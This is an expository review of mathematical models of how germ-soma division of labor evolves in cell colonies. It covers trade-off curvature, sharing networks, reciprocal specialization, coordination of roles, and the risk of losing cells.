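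Michod and colleagues argue that an initial cost is easier to measure than the full curvature of a trade-off. In their concave case, though, measuring the initial cost isn't enough, because how large it must be for specialization to pay depends on how strongly the rest of the curve bends the other way.

### Tasks that interfere with each other

A trade-off can also be convex without any fixed cost, if work on one task reduces a cell's performance at the other. Suppose that returns on effort are linear, but that the output of each job falls in proportion to the effort spent on the other:

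v = e × [1 − k(1 − e)] and b = (1 − e) × (1 − ke)

Here k measures the strength of the interference, from 0 to 1. Specialists avoid this interference because they do only one job. With k = 0, the trade-off is a straight line. With k = 0.5, an even split of effort yields 0.375 of each output, compared with 0.5 on the straight line. With k = 1, the formulas reduce to v = e² and b = (1 − e)², the same convex curve as a returns exponent of α = 2.

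Gavrilets (2010), in *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity*, includes this kind of interference in a model of cell colonies. One gene raises a cell's fertility but lowers its viability, and another does the reverse, because developing and maintaining either trait detracts from the other.

In volvocine algae, the interference arises because a cell uses the same structures to anchor its flagella and to divide. Michod and colleagues trace this "flagellation constraint" to the cell wall, which prevents the anchors from moving into position for division while they are still attached to the flagella. Green flagellates without a wall can move them. A volvocine cell can keep a working flagellum through as many as five divisions, which produce 32 cells, so the constraint becomes critical in colonies of about that size.

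Taking turns alone produces a linear trade-off, because a cell that swims for part of its life and divides for the rest exchanges one activity for the other in proportion. Convexity requires a further loss, such as time or energy spent switching between tasks. The loss may also fall on the colony as a whole. If all the cells in a colony of generalists divide at about the same time, the colony stops swimming for that period. The basic model leaves out this danger because it adds up each cell's lifetime contribution.

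Cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, turn nitrogen gas into ammonia with an enzyme called nitrogenase. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme, so a cell cannot do both jobs well at once, however much energy it has. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways around the problem. The single-celled *Cyanothece* and *Crocosphaera* photosynthesize by day and fix nitrogen at night, as does *Plectonema*, a filament of identical cells. *Trichodesmium*, also a filament, does both at the same time but in different cells, which look alike. *Anabaena* fixes nitrogen only in specialized cells called heterocysts.

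Photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation both support growth, so dividing them between cells is a task division of labor. In *Anabaena* it is also a reproductive division of labor, because heterocysts never divide. The species that photosynthesize by day and fix nitrogen at night show that interference between the two tasks does not make specialization inevitable. Specialists have an advantage only if alternating is inefficient or if the group needs both tasks done at once.

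### From concave to convex as colonies grow

Michod and colleagues predict that the trade-off is concave in single cells and becomes increasingly convex as groups get larger. Their main reason is that a cell in a larger colony must give up more survival before it can begin to reproduce. For example, a cell that produces a colony of 128 cells must grow about 128-fold before it divides.

The parent colony also has to carry its young. Larger embryos add volume, mass and drag, a burden that Michod and colleagues call the enlargement constraint. Doulcier and colleagues explain the same effect by noting that enlarged reproductive cells make a colony sink, so it must devote resources to more buoyant somatic cells to stay in the light. A single-celled alga doesn't have to do this. Herron, Ghimire and colleagues, in *Fitness trade-offs and developmental constraints in the evolution of soma*, describe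 the resulting hypothesis that somatic cells offset the increasing burden of reproduction, mainly by keeping the colony moving while it reproduces.

*Analysis of motility in multicellular Chlamydomonas reinhardtii evolved under predation* points out that a large organism also has more difficulty taking up nutrients and removing waste, because it has less surface for its volume than a small one. Beating flagella help with both by stirring the water around the colony. Somatic cells may also pass resources to the germ cells.

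The evidence that the curve starts out concave is weaker. Michod and colleagues infer it partly from the lack of specialists in small natural colonies and partly from the general expectation that returns on effort diminish. The theory is supposed to explain why small colonies lack specialists, so if that pattern is used to infer the curve's shape, it cannot also count as a successful prediction. The fact that single-celled species are generalists is not evidence about curvature either, because a lone cell has to both survive and reproduce whatever the curve's shape.

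The theory can also explain the link between colony size and sterile cells without any change in the curve. When only one cell can change at a time, the threshold cost above which that cell should be sterile falls as the colony grows. With a constant initial cost of 5%, the last cell should be a generalist in a ten-cell colony, where the threshold is 5.3%, but sterile in an eleven-cell colony, where it is 4.8%. Finding sterile cells only in larger colonies therefore does not establish that their trade-off is more convex.

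Telling these explanations apart requires curves measured in groups of different sizes. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* reports one relevant measurement, a convex trade-off in cell groups that evolved from single-celled *Chlamydomonas* within 500 generations of exposure to a predator.

### Breaking the trade-off

In the models so far, cells move along a curve that physiology and colony size determine. Bourrat and colleagues argue that evolution can also change what a cell or group can do, so that both traits improve together. They call this trade-off breaking and propose it as a sign of a transition in individuality, in which groups such as cell colonies become units of selection.

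In one scenario, cells first begin to form groups because of a mutation or a change in their surroundings. Selection then improves the groups within the limits the cells inherited from their single-celled ancestors. Finally, rare mutations overcome those limits.

Bourrat and colleagues model the last two phases by tracking a group's survival and growth. Most mutations that improve one trait worsen the other, with a correlation of −0.9 between the two effects, but a few improve both. If the two traits are equally variable, the variance of mutational effects is 19 times as large along the trade-off as across it. In the simulations, the population quickly moves along the original trade-off to the best available point, then slowly departs from the trade-off as the rarer mutations that improve both traits accumulate.

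Bourrat and colleagues see the same pattern in an evolution experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The experimenters selected groups of cells over repeated life cycles that alternated between a soma-like and a germ-like phase. Most of the 14 evolved lineages produced groups that persisted better but contained fewer cells. In two lineages, persistence improved without a loss of cells because a genetic switch moved the bacteria quickly and predictably between the phases. Bourrat and colleagues tentatively suggest that a higher mutation rate helped these two lineages evolve this rare solution.

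Their other example is *Anabaena*, which combines high rates of photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation. In the species that alternate between day and night, high photosynthesis goes with low nitrogen fixation. The *Anabaena* result is harder to interpret because the rates describe whole populations of cells. The average of two opposite specialists lies above a convex curve, so a filament with specialized cells could appear to escape the trade-off even if each of its cells were still subject to it.

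Recognizing a genuine break requires knowing the ancestor's limits. Bourrat and colleagues suggest reconstructing these limits from related species, inferring them from what would be best for a cell living alone, or measuring them directly in evolution experiments. Explanations based on convexity face the same difficulty, because the curve of a modern *Volvox* may differ from the one that favored the first sterile cells if cells and colonies changed after specialization began.

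In her review of *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, published by *eLife*, María Rebolleda-Gómez objected that organisms often escape trade-offs without becoming parts of a new individual. A zebra must divide its time between grazing and watching for predators. In a herd it can do better at both, and a mutation might even make zebras switch between the two according to their position in the group, but the herd would still not be an organism. Bourrat and colleagues replied that forming a herd is only the first phase of their scenario. They agreed that trade-off breaking is not sufficient for a transition but maintained that it is probably necessary.

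The editor, Will Ratcliff, doubted that too, because of his work with snowflake yeast, which grows in branching clusters. The yeast evolved elongated cells, which let clusters grow larger but slow the growth of individual cells. Selection among clusters clearly produced this group-level adaptation, yet the yeast moved along a trade-off without breaking it. Bourrat and colleagues classified the change of shape as improvement within inherited limits, and left open whether the yeast's later innovations count as a break.

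Another reviewer, Corina Tarnita, questioned the timing. She argued that newly formed groups have to compete with single cells from the start and may not survive long enough for rare mutations to help them. She pointed to experiments in which social insects showed a rudimentary division of labor as soon as they lived together, using behavior they already had. Bourrat and colleagues accepted that groups could instead escape the old trade-off in this way as they form, and added that this might be widespread in nature.

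## Sparse networks that favor specialists despite diminishing returns

The models so far put every cell's contribution to survival into a common pool. This assumption suits a swimming colony better than a filament or a branching cluster, where a cell may pass nutrients only to the cells attached to it. Yanni and colleagues modeled groups in which cells help only their neighbors, and found that specialists can do better than generalists even when returns on effort diminish (α below 1) and reproduction requires no initial investment of effort. The classical proof rules this out for a common pool.

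### Sharing with neighbors

As before, selection acts only between groups of clones, and a cell that puts a share e of its effort into survival produces v = e^α and b = (1 − e)^α. A network specifies which cells are neighbors. Each cell divides a fraction β of its viability equally among its neighbors and itself, and keeps the rest. A cell with two neighbors and β = 1 gives a third of its viability to each neighbor and keeps a third. No cell gives away all its viability, because it would die.

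Cells cannot share reproduction in this model. Yanni and colleagues give the example of a cell that has to grow to about twice its length before it divides. Two cells cannot each grow by half and combine the results.

Let u be the viability a cell has after sharing. Group fitness is the sum of each cell's own product of fecundity and viability:

W = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + b_N u_N

If β = 0, each cell has only the viability it produces, so generalists are always best, as among lone cells. If β = 1 and every cell is a neighbor of every other, each cell receives an equal share of the total, V/N. Group fitness is then

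W = (V/N) × B = VB/N

With N fixed, this ranks arrangements exactly as V × B does, so the classical result returns, including the tie at α = 1.

### A ring of four cells

The result changes when each cell has only two neighbors. Suppose four cells form a ring, with β = 1 and linear returns (α = 1). If all four are generalists, each produces v = 0.5 and b = 0.5. Each receives as much viability as it gives away, so group fitness is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.

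In the specialized group, helpers put all their effort into survival and alternate with reproducers, which put all theirs into reproduction. Each helper produces v = 1 and gives a third of it to each neighbor. Each reproducer has two helpers beside it, so it receives 2/3. Group fitness is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, a third more than for the generalists.

At α = 0.9, the generalists' score rises to about 1.15, still below the specialists' 4/3, which is again the same at every α.

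| Arrangement on the ring | W at α = 1 | W at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Four generalists | 1 | 1.15 |
| Helpers and reproducers alternating | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Two helpers side by side, two reproducers side by side | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last row contains the same four specialists in a worse order. Each reproducer has only one helper beside it, and each helper gives a third of its output to another helper, which cannot use it to reproduce. In a fully connected group of four, half of the helpers' output stays with helpers. At α = 1, this waste cancels the benefit of specializing, and specialists and generalists both score 1.

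### How far returns can diminish

The smallest α at which specialization pays depends on how much of a cell's viability reaches cells in the opposite role. Call this fraction s. Start with generalists that split their effort evenly, and let half of them shift a small amount of effort δ toward survival while the other half shift the same amount toward reproduction. Each cell now has one larger output, h = (1/2 + δ)^α, and one smaller output, l = (1/2 − δ)^α. If all the cells have the same number of neighbors and the same s, average fitness per cell is

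W/N = hl + (s/2) × (h − l)²

The first term falls as the cells diverge, because each cell's own two outputs become less balanced. The second rises, because more of the helpers' viability reaches cells with high fecundity. For small δ, the first term loses about 4αδ² and the second gains about 8sα²δ², both as fractions of the generalists' fitness. The gain is larger when

α > 1/(2s)

In a fully connected group, half of the equal shares go to cells in the opposite role, so s = β/2. On a ring with alternating roles, two of the three shares go to the opposite role, so s = 2β/3. Yanni and colleagues also consider a balanced two-sided network, in which cells form two equal sets and each cell is a neighbor of every cell in the other set and none in its own. With one role per set, every share goes to the opposite role except the one a cell gives itself.

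| Network | s | α must exceed | Threshold for ten cells with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | β/2 | 1/β | 1 |
| Ring | 2β/3 | 3/(4β) | 0.75 |
| Balanced two-sided | βN/(N + 2) | (N + 2)/(2Nβ) | 0.6 |

Yanni and colleagues obtain these thresholds from the second derivatives of group fitness at the point where every cell splits its effort evenly between survival and reproduction. Below the threshold, every small departure from that point lowers fitness. Above it, at least one departure raises fitness, and on these networks the first to do so is the split into two opposite roles.

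On a ring, specialists can succeed with diminishing returns only if cells share more than three quarters of their viability. If cells share half (β = 0.5), the threshold is α = 1.5, so returns have to accelerate strongly. In a fully connected group, incomplete sharing also raises the threshold above 1.

Above the thresholds, generalists are no longer the best arrangement, but the best one may be only partly specialized. On a ring with β = 1, where the threshold is α = 0.75, complete specialists have a higher fitness than generalists only when α exceeds about 0.79. Between these values, an intermediate arrangement is better than either. At α = 0.77, a ring of four cells that alternately devote 85% and 15% of their effort to survival has a fitness of about 1.383, compared with 1.376 for generalists and 1.333 for complete specialists.

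When cells share less, the order of the two thresholds reverses. At β = 0.5, complete specialists on a ring are fitter than generalists once α passes about 1.29, but small departures from generalism do not increase fitness until α reaches 1.5. Between these values, selection on small changes could leave a group of generalists stuck at a lower fitness than complete specialists would have.

On a concave curve, specialization also stops just short of complete sterility, because the first bit of effort a helper puts into reproduction yields a large return and the helper has kept some viability to go with it. In the best split on a ring with β = 1, each cell puts about 0.1% of its effort into its minor job at α = 0.9 and about 6% at α = 0.8.

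### Total output and useful output

Reviewers of the paper asked how a concave curve could favor specialists, and whether the model contained a hidden convex function. Their question rests on Jensen's inequality. For a concave function, the average output across several levels of effort is less than the output at the average effort. Two opposite specialists therefore produce less total viability and less total fecundity than two generalists. At α = 0.9, specialists average 0.5 of each, while generalists average 0.536.

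Yanni and colleagues replied that the inequality holds in their model but limits only how much the cells produce. Group fitness also depends on which cells receive the viability. Sharing moves viability around without changing the total, so the definition of covariance gives

W/N = mean(v) × mean(b) + Cov(u, b)

The first term measures total production, which is always higher for generalists when the curve is concave. The covariance is positive if the cells that end up with the most viability are also the most fecund. In a fully connected group with β = 1, every cell has the same u, so the covariance is zero and only total production matters.

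On the ring at α = 0.9, alternating specialists produce less than generalists, but more of their output goes where it can contribute to reproduction. The generalists have a first term of 0.536² = 0.287 and no covariance. The specialists have a first term of 0.25, but their reproducers have u = 2/3 and their helpers u = 1/3, which adds a covariance of 0.083 and brings the total to 0.333.

When the group's cells diverge in opposite directions, the group's gain accelerates, growing with the square of the difference between h and l. This happens even though no cell's trade-off curve has become convex.

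### How many neighbors must be helpers

Yanni and colleagues derive a simple condition for large groups in which each cell has z neighbors. They set α = β = 1, which makes returns linear, because specialists favored under linear returns are also favored under slightly diminishing ones. Half the cells are helpers and half are reproducers, and f is the average fraction of a reproducer's neighbors that are helpers.

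Each helper gives 1/(z + 1) to each neighbor, so a reproducer receives zf/(z + 1) on average. With N/2 reproducers, the specialists' fitness is zfN/[2(z + 1)], compared with N/4 for generalists. Specialists do better when

f > 1/2 + 1/(2z)

When each cell has two neighbors, specialization pays only if f, the fraction of a reproducer's neighbors that are helpers, exceeds 3/4. This threshold falls to 2/3 with three neighbors and 5/8 with four. With only one neighbor, f would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so isolated pairs gain nothing from specializing. If roles are assigned at random, f is about one half, which is too low for any number of neighbors. In a fully connected group, f equals the threshold, which gives the classical tie between specialists and generalists.

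Yanni and colleagues extend the condition to other proportions of helpers and reproducers, and infer that a larger share of reproducers makes specialization easier. This holds only if f stays the same, and f eventually falls as that share grows, because each reproducer has fewer helpers to draw on. On a ring with two reproducers for every helper, the condition requires f to exceed 9/16, but f can be at most 1/2. When all cells have the same number of neighbors, the fitness of complete specialists is the number of links between helpers and reproducers, divided by z + 1. Swapping the two roles does not change that number, so two reproducers per helper are no better than two helpers per reproducer.

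When cells have different numbers of neighbors, group fitness depends on which cells reproduce and which help. Consider a star of five cells, in which four outer cells are each connected only to the center. If the central cell reproduces and the others help, each helper gives half its output to the center, and group fitness is 4 × 1/2 = 2. Five generalists would have a fitness of 1.25 at α = 1. If the central cell helps and the others reproduce, it gives each of them a fifth of its output, and group fitness is 0.8.

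By Yanni and colleagues' own fitness expressions, specialists do not always win in a large star, although the paper concludes that they do for all values of α and β. With N outer cells, the specialists' fitness is βN/2 and the generalists' is approximately N/4^α. The generalists therefore have the higher fitness when α is below 1/2, even with β = 1.

### Random networks, filaments and trees

To find out how common such networks are, Yanni and colleagues generated random ones, including each possible link with a fixed probability. For each network they searched numerically for the division of effort with the highest group fitness, so the links were random but each role was placed where it worked best. Many networks with few links did best with specialists at values of α below 1, in groups ranging from ten cells to at least a hundred. Generalists remained best below α = 1 only when the network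 had almost no links or almost all of them. Yanni and colleagues conjecture that specialization arises most easily when a network has just enough links that it probably holds together in one piece.

Having few links only partly explains why these networks favor specialists. The reviewers noted that a ring of ten cells has fewer links than a balanced two-sided network of ten, yet has a higher threshold. They suggested that the threshold depends on how nearly a network divides into two sets with most links running between them. Yanni and colleagues largely agreed, and added that networks with few links tend to come close to this division. A filament or tree has no loops, so roles can always alternate along it, but a ring with an odd number of cells must have two neighbors with the same role. With β = 1, the formula of Yanni and colleagues gives a threshold of 1 for a ring of three, which is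 fully connected, 0.83 for a ring of five and 0.77 for a ring of eleven.

In filaments and trees, the end cells have fewer neighbors than the others, so a group of identical generalists is never exactly optimal, even at low α. Cells in the best arrangement always differ, though perhaps only slightly. In simulations, strong specialization evolved in both shapes at values of α below 1. As an approximate threshold for specialization, Yanni and colleagues calculated the α at which the curvature of group fitness at the generalist point stops being negative in every direction. This threshold fell as filaments and trees grew, then leveled off at a few tens of cells.

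These shapes arise easily, because cells that fail to separate after dividing remain attached to their parents and offspring. Yanni and colleagues cite 1.2-billion-year-old fossils of filamentous red algae and the branching clusters of snowflake yeast as examples. They also note that plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae evolved complex bodies independently, and that all of them build those bodies from permanently attached cells. This history is compatible with the model, but it does not show that returns were diminishing when specialists first appeared. It also does not prove that cells share benefits only with the cells they are attached to.

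Staps and Tarnita (2020), in *How geometry shapes division of labor*, give two biological examples. A fruit fly's egg develops in a cluster of connected cells, where one becomes the egg and the rest support it, much like the star with a reproducer at its center. The second example, the regular spacing of nitrogen-fixing cells in cyanobacteria filaments, fits less closely. With one helper for every ten reproducers and sharing only between immediate neighbors, each stretch of 11 cells would score 0.67, compared with 2.75 for generalists at α = 1. But in *Anabaena*, the ordinary cells also photosynthesize for themselves, and nitrogen has to reach cells several places away. Kramer and Kümmerli (2021), in *Losing out to improve group fitness*, considered it still unclear whether any real division of labor evolved without accelerating returns.

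### Evolving the pattern

The thresholds come from calculus, so Yanni and colleagues used simulations to check whether selection would produce the specialists. Each population contained 1,000 groups of ten cells, which started with random divisions of effort. In every generation, each group had a 2% chance of a mutation that slightly changed its cells' efforts. Groups with a higher fitness rank were more likely to leave offspring, and the number of groups stayed constant. The researchers ran the simulation for 1,000 generations at each combination of α from 0.5 to 1.5 and β from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

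The specialization score ranged from 0, if every cell split its effort evenly, to 1, if every cell put all its effort into one job. On the fully connected network, high specialization evolved only with α above 1. On the ring and the balanced two-sided network, it also evolved with α below 1, in close agreement with the calculated thresholds. Helpers and reproducers on the ring came to alternate without any rule requiring it.

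In further simulations, sharing also had to evolve. All cells began with β = 0, and mutations could change how much one cell in a group shared. Sharing is neutral among identical generalists on a ring, because every cell uses what it receives equally well. Sharing and differences between cells each make the other beneficial. After 100,000 steps, specialists had again evolved on the ring and the two-sided network at values of α below 1.

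Each simulated group inherited a separate effort value for every position in the network, so a cell's role could depend on its exact position. Cooper and colleagues reply that specialists need some coordination of this kind whenever returns do not accelerate.

### When cells can share reproduction too

The assumption that cells cannot share reproduction may not hold, because one cell might supply the materials another needs to reproduce. Yanni and colleagues acknowledge this and tested a version of the model in which cells share both goods, each with its own β. Specialists could still succeed with diminishing returns if cells shared much of one good and little of the other.

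The ring of four shows why the difference matters. Let cells put all their viability into sharing, along with a fraction t of their fecundity. The fitness of alternating specialists is then

W = 4/3 − 4t/9

This equals the original 4/3 when t = 0 and falls to 8/9 when t = 1, below the generalists' score of 1 at α = 1. It falls because each reproducer then gives two thirds of its fecundity to helpers, which have less viability to combine with it. At α = 1, specialists score higher than generalists when t is below 3/4. At α = 0.9, the generalists' higher score lowers that limit to about 0.41.

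## Three routes to specialization and the need for coordination

Specialists on a ring need to alternate, which requires coordination, meaning any mechanism other than chance that determines which member takes which role. Cooper and colleagues asked when specialization is beneficial without coordination. The answer depends on why specialists do better, so they first separated the possible reasons.

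Cooper and colleagues applied a general model, published by Claus Rueffler, Joachim Hermisson and Günter Wagner in 2012, to survival and reproduction. The University of Vienna's *The Evolution of Division of Labour* (2012) explains that the model covers any organism whose repeated parts, such as cells, teeth or the body segments of a millipede, share several tasks.

### Small departures from uniform effort

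Take a group of generalists that all put the same share of their effort into survival, and suppose that no other uniform share would give the group a higher fitness. Now divide the members into prospective helpers, whose survival effort changes by x, and prospective reproducers, whose survival effort changes by y. If both changes are small, group fitness changes by approximately

ΔW ≈ W_h x + W_r y + ½W_hh x² + ½W_rr y² + W_hr xy

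This is a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point using its slopes and curvatures there. W_h and W_hh are the slope and curvature of group fitness when only the helpers change, and W_r and W_rr are the slope and curvature when only the reproducers change. W_hr measures how a change by the reproducers alters the value of a change by the helpers. If some combination with x greater than y makes the total positive, a group of generalists is no longer the best arrangement.

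The slopes matter if members differ from the start. Because the uniform effort is already the best one, changing everyone's effort by the same small amount brings no first-order gain, so W_r = −W_h and the first two terms reduce to W_h(x − y). W_h is zero if members are interchangeable. If W_h is not zero, some small split in effort raises fitness whatever the curvatures, because the squares of small changes are much smaller than the changes themselves. For example, the position of teeth in the mouth suits some to cutting food and others to grinding it, so they became incisors and molars.

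The curvatures W_hh and W_rr matter if returns accelerate. A positive W_hh means the group gains when only the helpers change. For example, the four-cell group with α = 2 gained when a single generalist moved toward survival.

The last term produces reciprocal specialization, a gain that appears only when some members help more while others reproduce more. The ring of four shows how. Let λ be the share of a helper's benefit that goes to others, which on a ring means its two neighbors. With linear returns and alternating roles, the expansion is exact:

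ΔW = −2(1 − λ)(x² + y²) − 4λxy

Suppose λ = 2/3. If the two helpers each move a tenth of their effort toward survival and the reproducers don't change theirs, group fitness falls from 1 to 0.993. If the reproducers also move a tenth of their effort toward reproduction, xy is negative and fitness rises to 1.013.

Cooper and colleagues point out that the two changes need not happen in the same mutation. If the helpers' slightly harmful change spreads by chance, the reproducers do best by moving a fifth of their effort toward reproduction, which brings the ring's fitness to 1.02. In general, without first-order terms and with both own curvatures (W_hh and W_rr) negative, reciprocal specialization is favored if W_hr² exceeds W_hh × W_rr.

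### What the expansion leaves out

On the ring, the xy term arises because each cell's fecundity multiplies the viability it receives. Cooper and colleagues also considered a version in which the benefits and costs of helping are added together instead. In that version, reciprocal specialization is advantageous only if help from one set of members makes help from the other less valuable.

This route is also unavailable if all members have the same viability and returns do not accelerate. Cooper and colleagues note that the cells of a volvocine colony have the same viability because the colony swims or sinks as a unit. In the basic model, W = V × B, specialization is therefore favored only if cells differ or returns accelerate.

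Even so, the three routes do not separate every case cleanly. In a four-cell group with a common pool and α = 1.2, group fitness falls from 3.031 to 3.028 if one cell moves a tenth of its effort toward survival. If a second cell makes the opposite move, fitness rises to 3.046. This gain appears in the cross term of the expansion, although it comes from a convex trade-off curve.

The expansion also describes only small changes. The initial cost of reproduction makes a trade-off curve convex overall, but a generalist sits on a straight part of it. Small changes from that point look neutral, and the advantage of sterility appears only when a cell stops reproducing altogether.

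### How much a helper must give away

To avoid special cases at the ends of a filament, Cooper and colleagues analyzed a ring with an even number of cells. With linear returns, reciprocal specialization is advantageous when λ exceeds 1/2, so a helper must give its neighbors more than it keeps.

This agrees with the threshold Yanni and colleagues derived. On their ring, two thirds of the shared fraction β goes to neighbors, so λ = 2β/3. Their condition for linear returns, β > 3/4, is therefore the same as λ > 1/2.

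If returns diminish, a helper has to give away more. Cooper and colleagues keep fecundity linear and let only the returns on survival effort vary, with exponent α. Their condition for the ring then becomes

λ > 1/2 + (1 − α)/(4α)

At α = 0.5, a helper must give away more than three quarters of what it produces.

Cooper and colleagues also found that specialization can be favored without a sparse network. In a well-mixed group of n cells, each cell keeps a share 1 − λ of its output and divides the rest equally among the others. With linear returns, specialization is favored if λ exceeds (n − 1)/n. At that threshold, a helper keeps as much of its output as it gives to each other cell, so specialization requires helpers to give each of the others more than they keep.

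In a well-mixed group of four with two helpers and two reproducers, each reproducer receives λ/3 from each helper, so group fitness is 4λ/3. A group of generalists has a fitness of 1, so specialists have higher fitness when λ is above 3/4. On a ring of four, each reproducer receives λ/2 from each of its two helpers, so group fitness is 2λ and the threshold falls to λ = 1/2.

Yanni and colleagues found no specialists in fully connected groups with linear or diminishing returns because a cell in their model always keeps at least as much as it gives to any one neighbor. λ reaches its maximum, (n − 1)/n, with complete sharing.

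Reviewers asked whether such generous helpers exist. Cooper and colleagues gave the example of *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba whose cells gather into a fruiting body. The stalk cells help the others disperse and gain nothing themselves. Some *Salmonella* cells likewise sacrifice themselves during an infection. In cyanobacteria, reproductive cells may absorb more of the captured nitrogen than the helpers keep, because growth and division take a lot of energy.

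The reviewers also objected that a cell sharing all its viability should be dead. Cooper and colleagues replied that their model treats sharing as a single act, after which the helper dies. They acknowledge that their model, like the earlier ones, also simplifies by assuming that a helper produces the same benefit however low its own viability is. If weaker helpers produced less over their lives, the advantage of specializing could shrink.

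### One condition for many networks

The ring and the well-mixed group are special cases of a simple formula. Suppose every cell has d neighbors and returns are linear, and let x now stand for each cell's departure from uniform effort. The change in group fitness is

ΔW = (λ/d) × (sum over links of the squared difference in x) − (sum over cells of x²)

The first sum is large when neighbors move in opposite directions. The second is the cost of unbalancing each cell's own viability and fecundity. Let μ be the highest value that the first sum can have relative to the second. Some form of specialization then pays if

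λμ > d

μ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix. Cooper and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how well the cells can be split into two sets with most links running between them. It reaches its maximum of 2d when every link runs between the two sets, as on a ring with an even number of cells, and the threshold is then λ = 1/2. In a well-mixed group, d is n − 1 and μ is n, so the threshold is (n − 1)/n. For every other network in which all n cells have the same number of neighbors, the threshold is between 1/2 and (n − 1)/n, inclusive.

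### Members that differ from the start

The formula applies only if all cells have the same number of neighbors. Otherwise the cells have different prospects from the start, and with linear returns some specialization is beneficial for any λ above zero.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a branching group in which cells with two neighbors alternate with cells with three. If the group closes on itself, it forms a dodecahedron, with 20 three-neighbor cells at the corners and 30 two-neighbor cells along the edges. If all 50 cells split their effort evenly and λ = 1/2, the corner cells have a viability of 0.625 and the edge cells 0.417. Fecundity adds more to group fitness in a cell that is likely to survive, so the corner cells should reproduce more and the edge cells should help more. If every cell shifts a tenth of its effort accordingly, group fitness rises from 12.5 to 13.

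Specialization can still be very slight. At λ = 0.1, the best small adjustment moves about 1% of an edge cell's effort toward survival and about 1.5% of a corner cell's effort toward reproduction.

Cells may also differ in what they can do. Tverskoi and colleagues gave each cell its own trade-off curve in the common-pool model. They suggest that these differences could arise from factors such as mutations, unequal cell divisions and a cell's position. For example, a cell in the interior of an algal colony may be badly placed to help it swim.

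With linear curves, even slight differences in slope between cells favor specialists over generalists, which would otherwise do equally well. Suppose one cell loses 0.9 units of viability for each unit of fecundity it gains, and another loses 1.1. Shifting a unit of fecundity from the second cell to the first leaves total fecundity unchanged and raises total viability by 0.2. The same argument applies to any two cells with different slopes. If all the slopes differ, the best colony is unique, and at most one of its cells is a generalist. The cells that lose the least viability per unit of fecundity become germ, and those that lose the most become soma.

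With concave curves, the differences must be larger, or one component of fitness must matter much more than the other. Tverskoi and colleagues give an example with three groups of cells, each of which they treat as a single unit:

| Unit | Trade-off curve | Maximum viability | Maximum fecundity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | v = 4 − b² | 4 | 2 |
| Second | v = 2 − b²/8 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | v = 3 − b²/3 | 3 | 3 |

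All three units contribute to both viability and fecundity when viability has twice the weight of fecundity in group fitness, but the second unit specializes completely in reproduction when the weights are reversed. Identical units with concave trade-off curves would not specialize in either case.

Tverskoi and colleagues conclude that a volvocine colony could evolve sterile cells without becoming larger. A move from mixed to still water might be enough if the colony's cells already differed. They also criticize Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner's 2012 model because, although general, it does not predict whether specialization will emerge in a particular system.

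Cooper and colleagues expect differences between members to matter less within a species, because the earliest groups probably consisted of clones or close relatives. But genetically identical cells can still live in different surroundings, a case Tverskoi and Gavrilets modeled in *The evolution of germ-soma specialization under different genetic and environmental effects* (2022). In their model, each cell's microenvironment altered the activity of its genes. Specialization evolved more readily when the colony had more environmental gradients and when the trade-off was more convex.

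Partners from different species nearly always differ from the start. In *Mutualism and division of labour*, Fewell and Bronstein (2025) find that physical and physiological specialization often goes much further in mutualisms, in which each species supplies something the other needs, than in the division of labor within social groups. This is what we would expect if existing differences make specialization easy.

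### Roles assigned by chance

Cooper and colleagues then removed coordination from their models. Each cell became a helper or a reproducer at random, without information about its position or its neighbors' roles. In every group structure they studied, selection now favored specialization only if returns accelerated.

The expansion shows why. When each cell's change in effort is random and independent of the others', the first-order terms average to zero because positive and negative changes cancel. The cross terms also average to zero, because a cell that helps more is no more likely to have a neighbor that reproduces more. Only the terms for each cell's own curvature remain, and they cannot be positive unless returns accelerate.

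With linear returns, the expected fitness of a group of n cells on any network is

W = n × [m(1 − m) − (1 − λ)σ²]

where m is the mean share of effort that cells put into survival and σ² is the variance of that share between cells. Variance lowers fitness whenever helpers keep any of the benefit, and is neutral if they give it all away. The table compares groups of four with linear returns. The coordinated groups have two helpers and two reproducers, which alternate on the ring, and in the random groups each cell takes either role with equal probability.

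| Group | λ | Generalists | Coordinated specialists | Random specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2/3 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Well mixed | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Well mixed | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |

Slightly accelerating returns may not be enough to make up for the lack of coordination. If both jobs have the same returns exponent α, small random differences among cells that otherwise split their effort evenly raise fitness only when α exceeds 1/λ, which is 1.5 on a ring with λ = 2/3. On this ring, complete specialists with random roles do better than generalists once α exceeds about 1.29.

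In a large group with a common pool, assigning roles at random does much less harm, because the proportions of helpers and reproducers are usually close to one half. Random specialists have (n − 1)/n times the expected fitness of specialists split exactly in half. That is 75% in a group of four but 97% in a group of 32, where random specialists beat generalists once α exceeds about 1.02. On a ring with an even number of cells, random roles halve the specialists' fitness regardless of the ring's size. Coordination therefore matters most in the sparse networks where specialists can succeed despite diminishing returns.

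### Lost and damaged parts

A group can also be left without a necessary role when a member dies. Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner found that this risk can oppose specialization. The University of Vienna explains that generalists have the advantage if losing specialized parts would stop a function completely.

In a pair of cells with a common pool and slightly accelerating returns (α = 1.1), a helper and a reproducer have a fitness of 1, compared with 0.87 for two generalists. If one cell dies before it contributes anything, a surviving specialist has a fitness of zero, whereas a surviving generalist has 0.22. Generalists therefore do better if the chance of losing one cell exceeds about 37%.

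The danger is smaller when several members fill each role. With linear returns, a group of 32 has a fitness of 256 whether it consists of generalists or an even split of specialists. Losing one cell reduces the generalists' fitness to 240.25 and the specialists' to 240. The danger remains serious for a group of any size if only one member fills a role.

Groups can also protect themselves by keeping spare members. Taborsky (2025) discusses simulations that included selection for redundancy in the workforce. Such selection might explain why so many social insects have idle workers. Taborsky adds that chance changes in membership affect small groups more than large ones.

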